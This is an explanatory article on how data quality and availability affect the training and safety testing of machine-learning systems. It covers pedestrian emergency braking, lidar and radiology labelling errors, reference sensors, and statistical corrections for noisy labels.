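# Data quality against data availability in training and testing safety-critical AI

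## Data quality, data availability and why safety evidence needs both

Safety-critical AI is software produced by machine learning whose mistakes can injure or kill people, such as a car's emergency braking system or a program that reads chest X-rays. Developers need data first to train the software and then to show that it is safe enough to use. For both purposes, they want a lot of accurate, realistic data that includes the rare situations in which people get hurt. They seldom get all of this. Correctly labelled recordings of dangerous moments are scarce and expensive, while cars with cameras collect thousands of hours of ordinary driving, mostly without labels.

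Automatic braking for pedestrians is an example of the problem. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, made this braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The rule covers pedestrians in daylight and darkness, at speeds up to 45 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed a two-year delay. It cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

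### Perception and decision

The perception component of such a car turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, for instance a list of pedestrians and their positions. The decision component predicts what those people will do and chooses the car's action.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an open demonstrator that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their course and speed. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.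 SMIRK's perception is learned from data, but its braking decision follows a fixed rule. Other developers also train the decision component, using recordings of what drivers and pedestrians did.

SMIRK can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for nothing, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas nobody in the car can counteract a sudden stop. Their requirements allow the component to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. Subtler errors also reach the decision component. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, mention a speed estimate that is too low and a pedestrian classified as a cyclist.

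### Training data, test data and the missing specification

Training data are the examples a learning algorithm uses to set the network's parameters. In supervised learning, each example comes with an answer, called a label, such as a box around a pedestrian. Test data are examples that developers keep back to estimate how often the finished component makes errors. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) recommend a separate set for this, which an independent team can use and which may include cases chosen to probe a particular weakness.

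With ordinary software, engineers write a specification first and check the program against it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, doubt that anyone can write a complete specification for recognizing a pedestrian, because people grasp such categories partly through examples. One response is to treat the data as the specification. Ashmore and colleagues hold that data encode the requirements for the model, and *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) treats data as detailed requirements on the component's behaviour.

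Salay and Czarnecki do not accept a training set as a substitute for a specification. A specification can cover infinitely many cases, while a training set is finite, possibly unrepresentative, and short of examples of dangerous situations. Success on the training set does not verify the model either, because the algorithm fitted the model to that set. They also estimated the effect of lacking a specification under ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles. About half of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods no longer apply, even if engineers can read the inner workings of the model.

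Whichever side is right, test data serve as part of the specification. If nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like, the test set's labels are the most explicit statement of the right answers available, and an error in them works like an error in a requirement. The choice of cases matters just as much, because a test set without children provides no evidence of how well the system recognises them.

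### Quality

"Quality" covers several properties that can come apart: the accuracy of the labels, fidelity, representativeness, and the independence of the test data from the training data. (The AMLAS framework and the standard ISO/PAS 8800 have their own lists, which overlap with this one.)

Label accuracy depends on what the labels are compared with. Hoss and colleagues distinguish ground truth, a perfect and objective description of the world, from a reference, an approximation that comes from a better source than the system under test. Only simulators provide ground truth, so road tests have to use reference labels. These labels can be imperfect, but they must be closer to the truth than the output of the system under test.

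The better source of reference data depends on what is being tested. People who draw boxes on the car's own camera images can judge well what the camera could have revealed, but they cannot mark a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. A drone overhead would film that pedestrian unless a treetop blocked its view. A satellite receiver in a backpack gives positions to within a few centimetres in the open, but it changes how the wearer looks to the sensors, and strangers in the street do not carry one. Hoss and colleagues warn that reference errors too rare to matter in a small research trial become likely over the distances that a safety claim requires. Human labellers also disagree because some cases have no settled answer, and Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist.

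Fidelity is how closely the data resemble what the car will meet in use. SMIRK's images come from a simulator, and Borg and colleagues found that this most weakens the negative examples, the things the component should ignore. Boxes, cones, pyramids, spheres and cylinders represent everything on a real roadside that might look like a person, so a low rate of ghost braking in the simulator is weak evidence that the rate will be low on a real road.

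Representativeness concerns the mix of cases in the data. Accurate recordings of German road signs can still be the wrong data for a car in Britain, to use Ashmore and colleagues' example. For pedestrians, the obvious gap is night. In nuScenes, a widely used hand-labelled dataset, 88% of the scenes show daytime driving, according to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026). Yet more than three quarters of fatal collisions with pedestrians happen in poor light, according to the analysis behind the 2024 US rule, as cited in 110km.ru's *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026).

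A test set is no longer independent when information from it leaks into development. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens when near-identical frames from one video end up in both the training and test sets or, less visibly, when both sets come from the same streets. The Cityscapes dataset avoids this by keeping all images of a city in the same set. Information also leaks gradually when developers try version after version on the same test set and keep whichever scores best, because this tunes the component to that set.

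### Availability

The simplest measure of data availability is the number of cases. Ordinary driving cases are now plentiful, but dangerous ones are scarce. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for rare and difficult situations. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected 70% of those, leaving roughly one mile in 3,000 of the original logs. The dataset Waymo released from this search contains about 12 hours of driving.

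The cost of data comes mainly from labelling it. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) lists labelling among the most expensive and error-prone tasks in building perception systems.

Data can also be unavailable because developers lack permission to use it. NVIDIA has about 3.1 million driving clips of 20 seconds each, some 17,000 hours, but *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes the set as proprietary. NVIDIA's *CASCADE*, a smaller set with labels for causes and effects in traffic, is open to approved users under a non-commercial research licence, which is of little use to a carmaker developing a commercial product. Practitioners told Saeeda and colleagues that uncertainty about privacy law often leads companies to leave out sensitive samples, so a legal limit on availability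 also makes the data less representative.

### Five sources of data compared

A dataset can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another. nuScenes has six cameras, radar, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and human labels, but only 5.6 hours of driving, about 40 minutes of it at night. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) assembles 36,204 hours of public dashcam video from 238 countries and territories, about 6,500 times as much. An off-the-shelf detector drew the boxes, and Alam and colleagues warn users not to treat them as manually validated. They also deliberately excluded crashes, which are heavily overrepresented in the clips people share online. This makes the collection more representative of everyday driving but a worse source of moments when a car has to brake hard.

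The table rates five sources for the braking car. The hours for nuScenes, Waymo and CROWD come from Alam and colleagues. *ReDrive* (2026) reports 1,200 hours for nuPlan, only a tenth of which include the full sensor data. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes the unlabelled example, a collection from the company NATIX.

| Measure | Hand-labelled sensor recordings | Machine-labelled fleet recordings | Unlabelled recordings | Simulation | Crash records |
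|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | Good for visible pedestrians | As good as the labelling model; often unchecked | No labels | Exact for whatever the simulator draws | Coded facts about the crash, no boxes |
| Fidelity | High | High | High if the camera matches the car's | Limited, above all for objects that resemble people | No sensor data |
| Representativeness | Few cities, mostly daytime | Few cities (nuPlan) to worldwide (CROWD) | Broad: 28 countries (NATIX) | Whatever mix the developers choose | Crashes only |
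| Independence of test from training | Good if the split is by city or trip | Doubtful if the labelling model and the component share training data | Good if the split is by trip | Doubtful if both sets use the same catalogue of objects | Good for perception, which cannot train on them |
| Number of cases | 5.6 hours (nuScenes), 11.3 hours (Waymo) | 120 hours with all sensors (nuPlan), 36,204 hours of dashcam video (CROWD) | About 5,500 hours (NATIX) | No fixed limit | National databases of reported crashes |
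| Rare dangerous cases | Very few | Few; none by design in CROWD | Few, and hard to find | As many as the developers think of | Every record |
| Cost per case | High | Low | Lowest | Low once the simulator exists | Low; the police already collect them |
| Permission to use | Often a licence or registration | Often a licence; CROWD gives links to videos, not copies | Faces and number plates blurred | Few obstacles beyond software licences | Available as tables |

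The US database of fatal crashes holds more than 170 coded items per crash, covering matters such as injuries and alcohol, and the British database holds about 50 per injury collision. Neither normally includes video, so perception components cannot learn from them. But developers can use crash records to learn which situations kill people, and without them nobody would know how poorly a mostly daytime dataset represents those situations.

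### What a safety claim consists of

Developers ultimately want to make a claim that is usually about a failure rate, the probability of a safety-related failure per case, per mile or per hour. For the braking car, this might be the share of pedestrians in its path for whom it fails to brake in time. A test yields only a count, so developers can't observe this probability directly. They can instead calculate an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. If the car stops at all 100 staged crossings, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is still nearly 3%.

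Such a figure holds only within the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as road type, weather, time of day and speed. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small. It covers rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Salay and Czarnecki describe it as starting with a list of hazards, from which safety goals and detailed requirements are derived, and ending with test results that show whether the software meets those requirements. Even for SMIRK's empty country road, the safety case rests on 34 pieces of evidence.

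That argument needs quality and availability for different reasons. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) separates doubt about a measured number, which is reflected in the width of its confidence interval, from doubt about whether the evidence behind it is valid. More test cases narrow the interval, but they don't make the evidence valid if the labels are wrong or the cases come from the wrong roads. A developer can then end up with a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A small test with flawless data leaves the upper confidence bound too high to be useful.

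### Why training forgives more than testing

Training looks for patterns across many examples, so if one labeller draws boxes a little too wide and another a little too narrow, the mistakes tend to cancel out. Abrecht and colleagues note that a small amount of label noise may even help a network cope with new cases. The mix of training data also need not match what the car meets on the road. Developers can deliberately over-represent rare cases or add footage from other cameras for variety. Ashmore and colleagues even see value in samples that the car will almost certainly never meet. If the training data do harm the network, a good test can still reveal it.

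A test has no such safeguard, because it counts single failures and a good component produces few of them. If the component misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the labellers overlook one in 1,000, most disagreements between them are the labellers' errors. Abrecht and colleagues point out that faulty labels can push the estimate either way, so a developer cannot assume that the true figure is better than the measured one. The mix of scenes also matters, because an average over mostly daytime scenes can hide a poor result at night.

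There are also limits to what more training data can fix. Practitioners told Saeeda and colleagues of doubts about whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter. If the labelling guide excludes such people, the network learns to ignore them, and more data labelled under the same guide will not correct this. A test set that follows the guide will then count every miss as a correct answer. Systematic label errors like this one, which recur in the same kind of case, are much more dangerous than random errors that cancel out. The type of error in the data largely determines how much cheap data a developer can safely train on and how little accurate data a convincing test needs. Often nobody can tell which type the data contain without the expensive labels that the cheap data were supposed to replace.

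## How accurate labels are made, what they cost and how they go wrong

People still make the most accurate labels, usually with software doing part of the drawing. If a test car's cameras and rotating lidar record a pedestrian waiting at a kerb, for example, the finished label is a three-dimensional box defined by seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for heading. The label also includes a class, such as "pedestrian", and an identity that stays the same from frame to frame. Errors can arise well before anyone draws the box.

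### From the sensors to an accepted box

Engineers first calibrate the sensors by measuring each one's position and direction on the car and putting all the recordings on one clock. A calibration error shifts every label in the same way. If the lidar points half a degree away from its recorded direction, a pedestrian 50 metres ahead ends up about 44 cm to one side. Timing matters less for pedestrians, who walk about 15 cm in the tenth of a second a lidar typically takes to make one full turn. Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch (2026) synchronised the sensors for *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors* using electronic triggers, hardware timestamps and a correction for delays in the car's data network. Calibration is paid for per car and per recording campaign, so it adds little to the cost of each labelled box.

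The labelling guide then specifies what annotators should mark. Guides can be very long, and a perception expert at a labelling company told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand one. They still leave gaps. A companion study on labelling requirements, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), mentions uncertainty over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. A guide also has to specify whether the box around a half-hidden person covers the whole body or only the visible part. An engineer at a carmaker warned that boxes that are too small cause problems for collision avoidance. Writing the guide takes expert time, and late changes cost more because annotators have to redo finished batches. If the guide contains a mistake, annotators who follow it will repeat that mistake systematically.

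Next, an annotator draws the box. In *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026), which presents a dataset recorded by a wheeled robot, the annotator sketches a rough box in the cloud of lidar points, tightens it in three flat views at right angles to each other, and checks how it lines up with the camera image. Few projects do this for every frame. For *OmniHD-Scenes* (2024), people corrected a detector's proposals in evenly spaced frames, and software filled in the frames between. This saves much work, but the same mistake may be repeated in many boxes around one person.

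A pedestrian's heading is hard to label because a few lidar points on a body seldom show which way it faces. Wu, He and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Semi-Automated Scheme for Infrastructure LiDAR Annotation*, took the heading from the direction of walking. If someone was standing still, their software used the direction in which the person later walked, and if the person never moved, it kept the initial heading. The labelled heading of our pedestrian at the kerb may therefore be a guess.

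Published labelling times vary widely. *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) derived a figure of 114 seconds per box from SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor scenes for which people spent 2,051 hours labelling 64,595 objects. *Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection from Lidar Point Cloud* (2020) used that figure as its benchmark for labelling road scenes. Wu and colleagues cite a dataset more comparable to road scenes, the pedestrian dataset STCrowd, for which 20 professionals spent 960 person-hours labelling 219,000 boxes, or about 16 seconds per box. Labelling from a single camera image takes longer, according to *ToosiCubix* (2025), because annotators must identify and name parts of each vehicle.

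| What people labelled | Method | Time per object |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor objects (SUN RGB-D) | By hand | 114 s |
| Vehicles in single camera images (*ToosiCubix*) | Marking named parts, such as the left rear wheel | 67 to 70 s |
| Objects in 3D, as cited in *Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection* | With help from a detector | About 30 s |
| Pedestrians in lidar data (STCrowd) | Professional annotators | About 16 s |
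| Road lidar (*Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection*) | One click per object, without a box | 2.5 s |
| Pedestrians in lidar sequences (Wu and colleagues) | Software follows each person and people correct it | 2.2 s, later 0.8 s |

Labelling can take many hours even when each box takes only seconds. The crossing that Wu and colleagues recorded had an average of 12 pedestrians per frame. At ten frames per second, an hour of such data needs more than 430,000 pedestrian boxes. Labelling them would take about 1,900 hours at the STCrowd rate and about 100 hours at the fastest rate in the table.

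Faster labelling can also be more accurate. Wu and colleagues asked two trained and two untrained people to label the same crowded sequence of 200 frames, once with a widely used tool and once with their own, which follows people automatically. They scored the results with F1, which penalises both missed objects and false ones. With the older tool, the trained annotators spent two hours on the pedestrians and scored 80.6%, while the untrained ones spent three hours and scored 68.0%. With the new tool, both pairs finished in under 50 minutes and scored above 96%. The experiment was small, and labelling the same sequence twice may have improved the results for whichever tool came second. People recognise figures in lidar data mainly by their movement, and an untrained annotator overlooked pedestrians an automatic brake has to detect, who were standing still, waiting to cross.

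Review should catch such omissions. The robot dataset had four reviewers for 16 annotators, and the work took about eight months. Commercial projects can be less thorough. In the companion study by Saeeda and colleagues, one interviewee described cutting manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%. The study links such cuts to partly hidden pedestrians being missed. Review can also make labels less consistent, since supervisors sometimes change a label only because they interpret the guide differently.

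The last step is deciding which labels to accept, and strict rules can make the labels more accurate but the data less representative. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a roadside dataset of vehicles, keeps a box only if it contains at least 40 lidar points. This removes the boxes that people can place least reliably, but it also removes distant and half-hidden objects from the standard test. The threshold would exclude a pedestrian at a much shorter distance than a car, because a smaller body reflects fewer laser pulses.

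### Eighteen kinds of error and how they spread

Saeeda and colleagues set out to list the errors practitioners meet. They interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including a carmaker, its suppliers and labelling specialists. Two researchers independently coded more than 50 hours of transcripts. The team dropped every error that came up three times or fewer, which left 18.

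| Dimension | Errors |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; omissions connected with privacy rules; missing rare cases; selection bias; poorly synchronised or calibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; badly drawn boxes; too much or too little detail; insufficient guidance; errors from human or automation bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators who do not know the purpose; faulty hand-offs; too little review and logging; no common standards; labels that do not match across sensors |

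Several entries on the list, such as the missing feedback loop, are causes of wrong labels more than wrong labels themselves. The list gives no error rates because the researchers counted mentions in interviews and did not inspect any datasets. It is more useful as a checklist, which is how four practitioners who reviewed it wanted to use it. One compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers keep for mechanical parts.

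The interviews are most informative about how errors pass between companies. A carmaker writes requirements and gives them to a supplier, who may give them to a labelling firm, and they can be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. Annotators often don't know what the labels are for, so they cannot judge which doubtful cases matter. One project inherited a list of object classes from the United States that had no entry for trams. If annotators have no way to send questions back, they repeat such an error in batch after batch, and the network learns it. The carmaker, several contracts removed from the cause, may not notice until the finished system fails.

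The companion study draws on the same panel of experts, so it adds detail but doesn't independently confirm the first study's findings. It groups the difficulties under rare cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and lack of resources. Rare cases and ambiguity are hard to fix together because a guide that covers every exception becomes too long to apply, while a short one leaves the exceptions to personal judgement. A data scientist at a supplier said that fixing errors caused by tight budgets had cost three times as much as proper labelling would have. Another interviewee had lost 15% of a project's lidar labels to conflicts between file versions. Some teams could label only a fifth of the data they had collected, and some kept their datasets small to protect quality, which risked leaving situations out.

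Practitioners recommended testing each labelling guide on a small batch first and recording which version of the rules applied to each label. These precautions are sensible, but neither study measured how many errors they prevent.

### Misplaced boxes around moving objects

Even careful annotators will misplace a box if they ignore when the lidar hit the object. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a private one. A rotating lidar hits different objects at different moments during its turn, but the datasets give all the boxes in a frame a single timestamp. If annotators simply fit a box to the points on a moving car, it marks where the car was when the laser hit it, which may be well ahead of or behind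 its position at the stated time. A car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres during one turn of the lidar. Software can correct for the recording car's movement because that car measures its own motion, but correcting for other road users requires an estimate of their motion, which nobody has at the start.

Justo Miro and colleagues corrected ten sequences from each dataset. For every object, their program searched for the positions, headings, speeds, turning rates and accelerations that gave a physically plausible path and fitted the lidar points. To judge the fit, it moved each point to where it would have been at the labelled time, then checked whether the points fell inside the object's box and close to its sides. A small extra term pushed the box away from the recording car, because lidar beams hit only the near side of an object.

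The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres away from the corrected ones. Three standard deviations of the error along the direction of travel came to 1.36 metres in Argoverse 2, 2.54 metres in MAN TruckScenes and 2.17 metres in the private data. The sideways figures were less than half as large. Errors grew with the object's speed but not with how far away it was.

No separate instrument recorded where these vehicles were, so the measured errors depend on the correction being right. The corrected boxes contain 17.5% to 30.5% more of the time-shifted lidar points, but the program searched for boxes with that property. The direction of the errors is better evidence for the correction. In Argoverse 2, the lidar points come after the labelled time, and the boxes tend to sit too far ahead. In the other two datasets, the lidar scans the busy side of the road before the labelled time, and the boxes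 tend to lag behind. Points in MAN TruckScenes lie within 50 milliseconds of the labelled time, enough for a vehicle at 30 metres per second to move 1.5 metres. Timing therefore cannot fully explain the largest errors there, and the correction itself may contribute to them.

The results also provide little information about pedestrians, because Justo Miro and colleagues left out everything slower than 3 metres per second and chose the fastest sequences in Argoverse 2. This error is negligible for a person at the kerb but can exceed a metre for a van approaching the crossing.

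To test how such errors affect a benchmark, Justo Miro and colleagues treated the validation labels of Argoverse 2 as correct and scored a detection network, VoxelNeXt, against them. They then shifted the labels at random, by distances that matched the spread they had measured, and scored the unchanged network again. Average precision, which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many false ones it reports, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. The average position error rose from 46 to 65 cm, and the benchmark's combined score fell from 23.0 to 18.7. The drops in average precision and combined score were larger than VoxelNeXt's lead over an earlier network, FSD, which was 2.3 and 0.3 points respectively. However, they did not rescore FSD on the shifted labels, so both networks might lose equally and keep their order.

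Random shifts also differ from the original error, which moves boxes in a consistent direction. If the training and test labels both put boxes too far ahead, the test score would stay high while the car misjudged the position of every fast vehicle. Only reference data from a different source could reveal this error.

### Reference data from other sensors

Boxes drawn on a car's own recordings are a poor check on its sensors, because a sensor fault, such as a lidar mounted at the wrong angle, also causes errors in the labels. Hoss and colleagues compare the alternatives by where the reference sensors are placed.

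Better sensors on the test car are the simplest option, because they go wherever the car goes. But they share its viewpoint, so they miss much of what is hidden behind other objects. They are also more useful for ordinary driver-assistance systems than for robotaxis, which often carry the best available sensors already. A cheaper variant takes a majority vote among the car's own sensor systems. If most of them detect a pedestrian and one does not, that one has probably failed. Voting needs no human labour and could cover billions of kilometres, but Hoss and colleagues found no published demonstration on real vehicles. It would also fail whenever fog or darkness blinded most of the sensors at once.

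Instruments on other road users give the most precise positions. Berthold and colleagues fitted seven vehicles with units that combine motion sensors with a satellite receiver, which uses a correction signal from a nearby ground station. The manufacturer says each unit is accurate to about 1 cm and 0.03 degrees in ideal conditions. When one car's position is measured from another, the errors of both units affect the result. The team also scanned the vehicles in three dimensions. Together, the scans and the units give each vehicle's exact outline and speed at any moment, which avoids the timing problem in Argoverse 2.

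The setting, however, is very artificial. The recordings with several vehicles last a little over 50 minutes and were made on a test track under open sky, and every target is one of seven vehicles. Some of these carry roof racks that affect what the sensors measure. Pedestrians can also be included, as in *Evaluating Roadside Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), where a person carries a portable receiver through a mock town. But satellite positioning degrades near trees and tall buildings. *ForVis* (2026), a dataset of drone flights in forests, reports only intermittent precise fixes beneath the canopy and does not use them as a reference there. City streets, where cars meet the most pedestrians, pose a similar difficulty.

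Roadside or overhead sensors work without receivers on other road users, and fewer obstacles block their view. Developers can tune the software to one location, and human checkers find mistakes more easily in a video from above. Roadside sensors cover only their own stretch of road. A helicopter can follow the car, but it is expensive.

Comparing an overhead view with another reference is also difficult. *Advanced computer vision for extracting georeferenced vehicle trajectories from drone imagery* (2024) compares drone tracks of an automated car with positions from the car's own satellite receiver. The two systems' clocks did not match, and the receiver may not have been at the centre of the box that the drone software drew around the car. The researchers could not treat either system's positions as the true ones, so they reported the gaps as differences, not errors.

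### Two kinds of label for a chest X-ray

The correct label for a medical image can be in doubt, whereas a pedestrian's position on the road is a matter of fact. Radiology reports are a cheap source of X-ray labels, because radiologists write them routinely and software can extract findings from the text. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, contains 377,000 images with labels from 228,000 reports. Sets labelled directly by experts are much smaller, such as VinDr-CXR, which has 18,000 images.

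In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) collected labels based on images and labels based on written reports for the same 650 examinations at a Cambridge hospital. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. The two sets of labels matched much more closely for some findings than for others. For some diseases, the model that ranked best against one set did badly against the other. The researchers scored the models with a measure that does not depend on how common a finding is, so the changes in ranking came from differences in which patients were labelled as ill.

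Other comparisons found large gaps too. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and a similar collection, CheXpert, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists reviewed labels suggested by language models for 1,000 cases. In 61.9% of the cases, most reviewers did not fully agree with the labels. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement because it includes reviewers who chose "agree mostly".

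Software sometimes misreads the reports, but labels from reports and labels from images also differed in the Cambridge study, where radiologists read the reports themselves. A doctor who writes a report may know that the patient has a fever or has just had surgery, while someone who labels the bare image does not. The two labels can therefore differ and both be correct, because the report reflects a judgement about the patient and the image label records only what one picture shows.

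Labels from panels of experts can also be uncertain. *CheXthought* (2026) measured agreement on 22,712 images that at least two readers had examined, using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Readers scored 0.92 for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and 0.90 for fluid around the lungs, but only 0.44 for lung opacity and 0.30 for pneumonia. Pneumonia is an infection that may look like other lung-clouding conditions on an X-ray, so readers often cannot diagnose it from the image alone. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists independently read 500 CheXpert images for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. All five saw it in 32 images, all five ruled it out in 200, and they disagreed on the other 268, more than half of the total.

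Agreement among readers does not prove that a label is accurate. Readers in *CheXthought* agreed almost perfectly about pneumothorax, but the two radiologists in the 120-image comparison often rejected the dataset's label for it. One possible reason, given in that comparison, is that pneumothorax can be hard to see on a frontal X-ray, so several readers of the same image may all miss what the treating doctor learned from another scan.

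A majority vote or a senior radiologist can always produce a single label, but that label doesn't show how divided the panel was. Fytas and colleagues follow the common practice of excluding uncertain labels from scoring. As with the 40-point rule for lidar boxes, the remaining labels are more reliable, but the test gives less information about performance on the cases that doctors find hardest.

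## When more training data makes up for noisier labels

With a fixed labelling budget, a developer can buy a few careful labels or many hasty ones. Many hasty labels are often better for training, as long as their errors are random rather than systematic.

### Weaker signals and wrong rules

Suppose a car's camera often records tall, dark shapes at dusk, and 60 out of every 100 are pedestrians. With accurate labels, every 100 training examples include 60 labeled "pedestrian" and 40 labeled "no pedestrian", a lead of 20. If annotators mislabel 20% of the shapes at random, they label 12 pedestrians as "no pedestrian" and 8 other objects as "pedestrian", which leaves 56 against 44. "Pedestrian" is still the more common label, and a large enough dataset will make its smaller lead of 12 detectable.

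Annotators might instead never mistake an object for a pedestrian but overlook 30% of the pedestrians. If 60 of 100 similar shapes are pedestrians, 42 are then labeled as pedestrians and 58 are not, so the network learns that these shapes are usually harmless. More data labeled this way would only make the wrong answer look more certain. With this error, a network that picks the likelier label reports a pedestrian only if the true probability is above 71%, because 70% of that probability must exceed one half.

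Overlooked objects are a common labeling error. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that missing annotations were the main source of label errors in all the datasets it covers.

### How many noisy labels replace an accurate one

The effect of random errors is easy to calculate when there are two classes. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let e be the share that annotators flip at random. A true +1 stays +1 with probability 1 − e and becomes −1 with probability e, so its average value is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. On average, the lead of one label over the other is multiplied by this factor. In the example above, e is 0.2, so the factor is 0.6 and a lead of 20 shrinks to 12.

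Label errors hardly change the random scatter around the lead, which has a standard deviation of about 10 for 100 labels either way. The ratio of scatter to lead is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs n / (1 − 2e)² noisy labels to match the precision of n accurate ones.

| Share of labels flipped at random | Noisy labels needed per accurate label | Cost relative to accurate labels, if noisy ones cost a tenth |
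|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 34% | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 45% | 100 | 10 |

If noisy labels cost a tenth as much as clean ones, they break even at an error rate e of about 0.34, where 1 / (1 − 2e)² = 10. If they cost a quarter as much, the break-even rate is 0.25. Real error rates are usually much lower. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. If those errors were all random, about a quarter more data would make up for them.

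The calculation rests on several assumptions, and road data violate most of them:

- Errors are equally likely in both directions and do not depend on the content of the image.
- The two classes are roughly balanced. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 roadside objects are pedestrians and annotators flip 20% of all labels. Then 8 pedestrians keep their label, but 198 other objects gain one. Estimating the true share of pedestrians as precisely as with accurate labels now takes about 46 times as many labels, where the simple formula gives 2.8.
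- The accurate labels contain no errors. If they do, noisy labels compare somewhat better.
- New images are free and unlimited. Each extra label needs another recording, and for dangerous moments there may not be one.

The last assumption limits the strategy most. A developer can easily find three times as many images of ordinary traffic, but not of children running into the road at night.

### Correcting the loss when the error rates are known

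More data cannot repair a one-sided error, but a change to the training objective sometimes can. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to do this when each class has its own fixed error rate. Let ρ₊ be the probability that annotators overlook a pedestrian, and ρ₋ the probability that they mark one where there is none. Training normally minimises the average loss, a number that measures how badly each prediction fits its label. The correction works as follows:

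1. Estimate ρ₊ and ρ₋.
2. For each image, calculate two losses for the network's prediction: L₊, as if the right label were "pedestrian", and L₋, as if it were "no pedestrian".
3. If the image carries the label "pedestrian", replace its loss with [(1 − ρ₋)L₊ − ρ₊L₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). If it carries the label "no pedestrian", use [(1 − ρ₊)L₋ − ρ₋L₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).
4. Train the network to minimise the average of these corrected losses.

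The corrected loss is wrong for any single image, but its average is correct. If an image shows a real pedestrian and the network is 90% sure of it, L₊ is about 0.1 and L₋ is about 2.3. With both error rates at 20%, the corrected loss is −0.63 if the annotator labelled the image correctly and 3.03 if not. Weighted by their probabilities of 80% and 20%, these values average 0.1, the loss that an accurate label would give.

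The corrected losses vary more than the original ones, so estimating their average accurately takes more data. Natarajan and colleagues' error bound contains the factor 1 / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). Such bounds typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so the number of examples needed grows with the square of this factor. When both error rates equal e, that square is again 1 / (1 − 2e)².

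They also proved that a simpler remedy works, which is to weight the two labels differently in training. If annotators overlook 30% of pedestrians and invent none, "pedestrian" labels should get a weight of 0.65 and the others 0.35. This moves the network's threshold from 71% back to 50%. On an artificial dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

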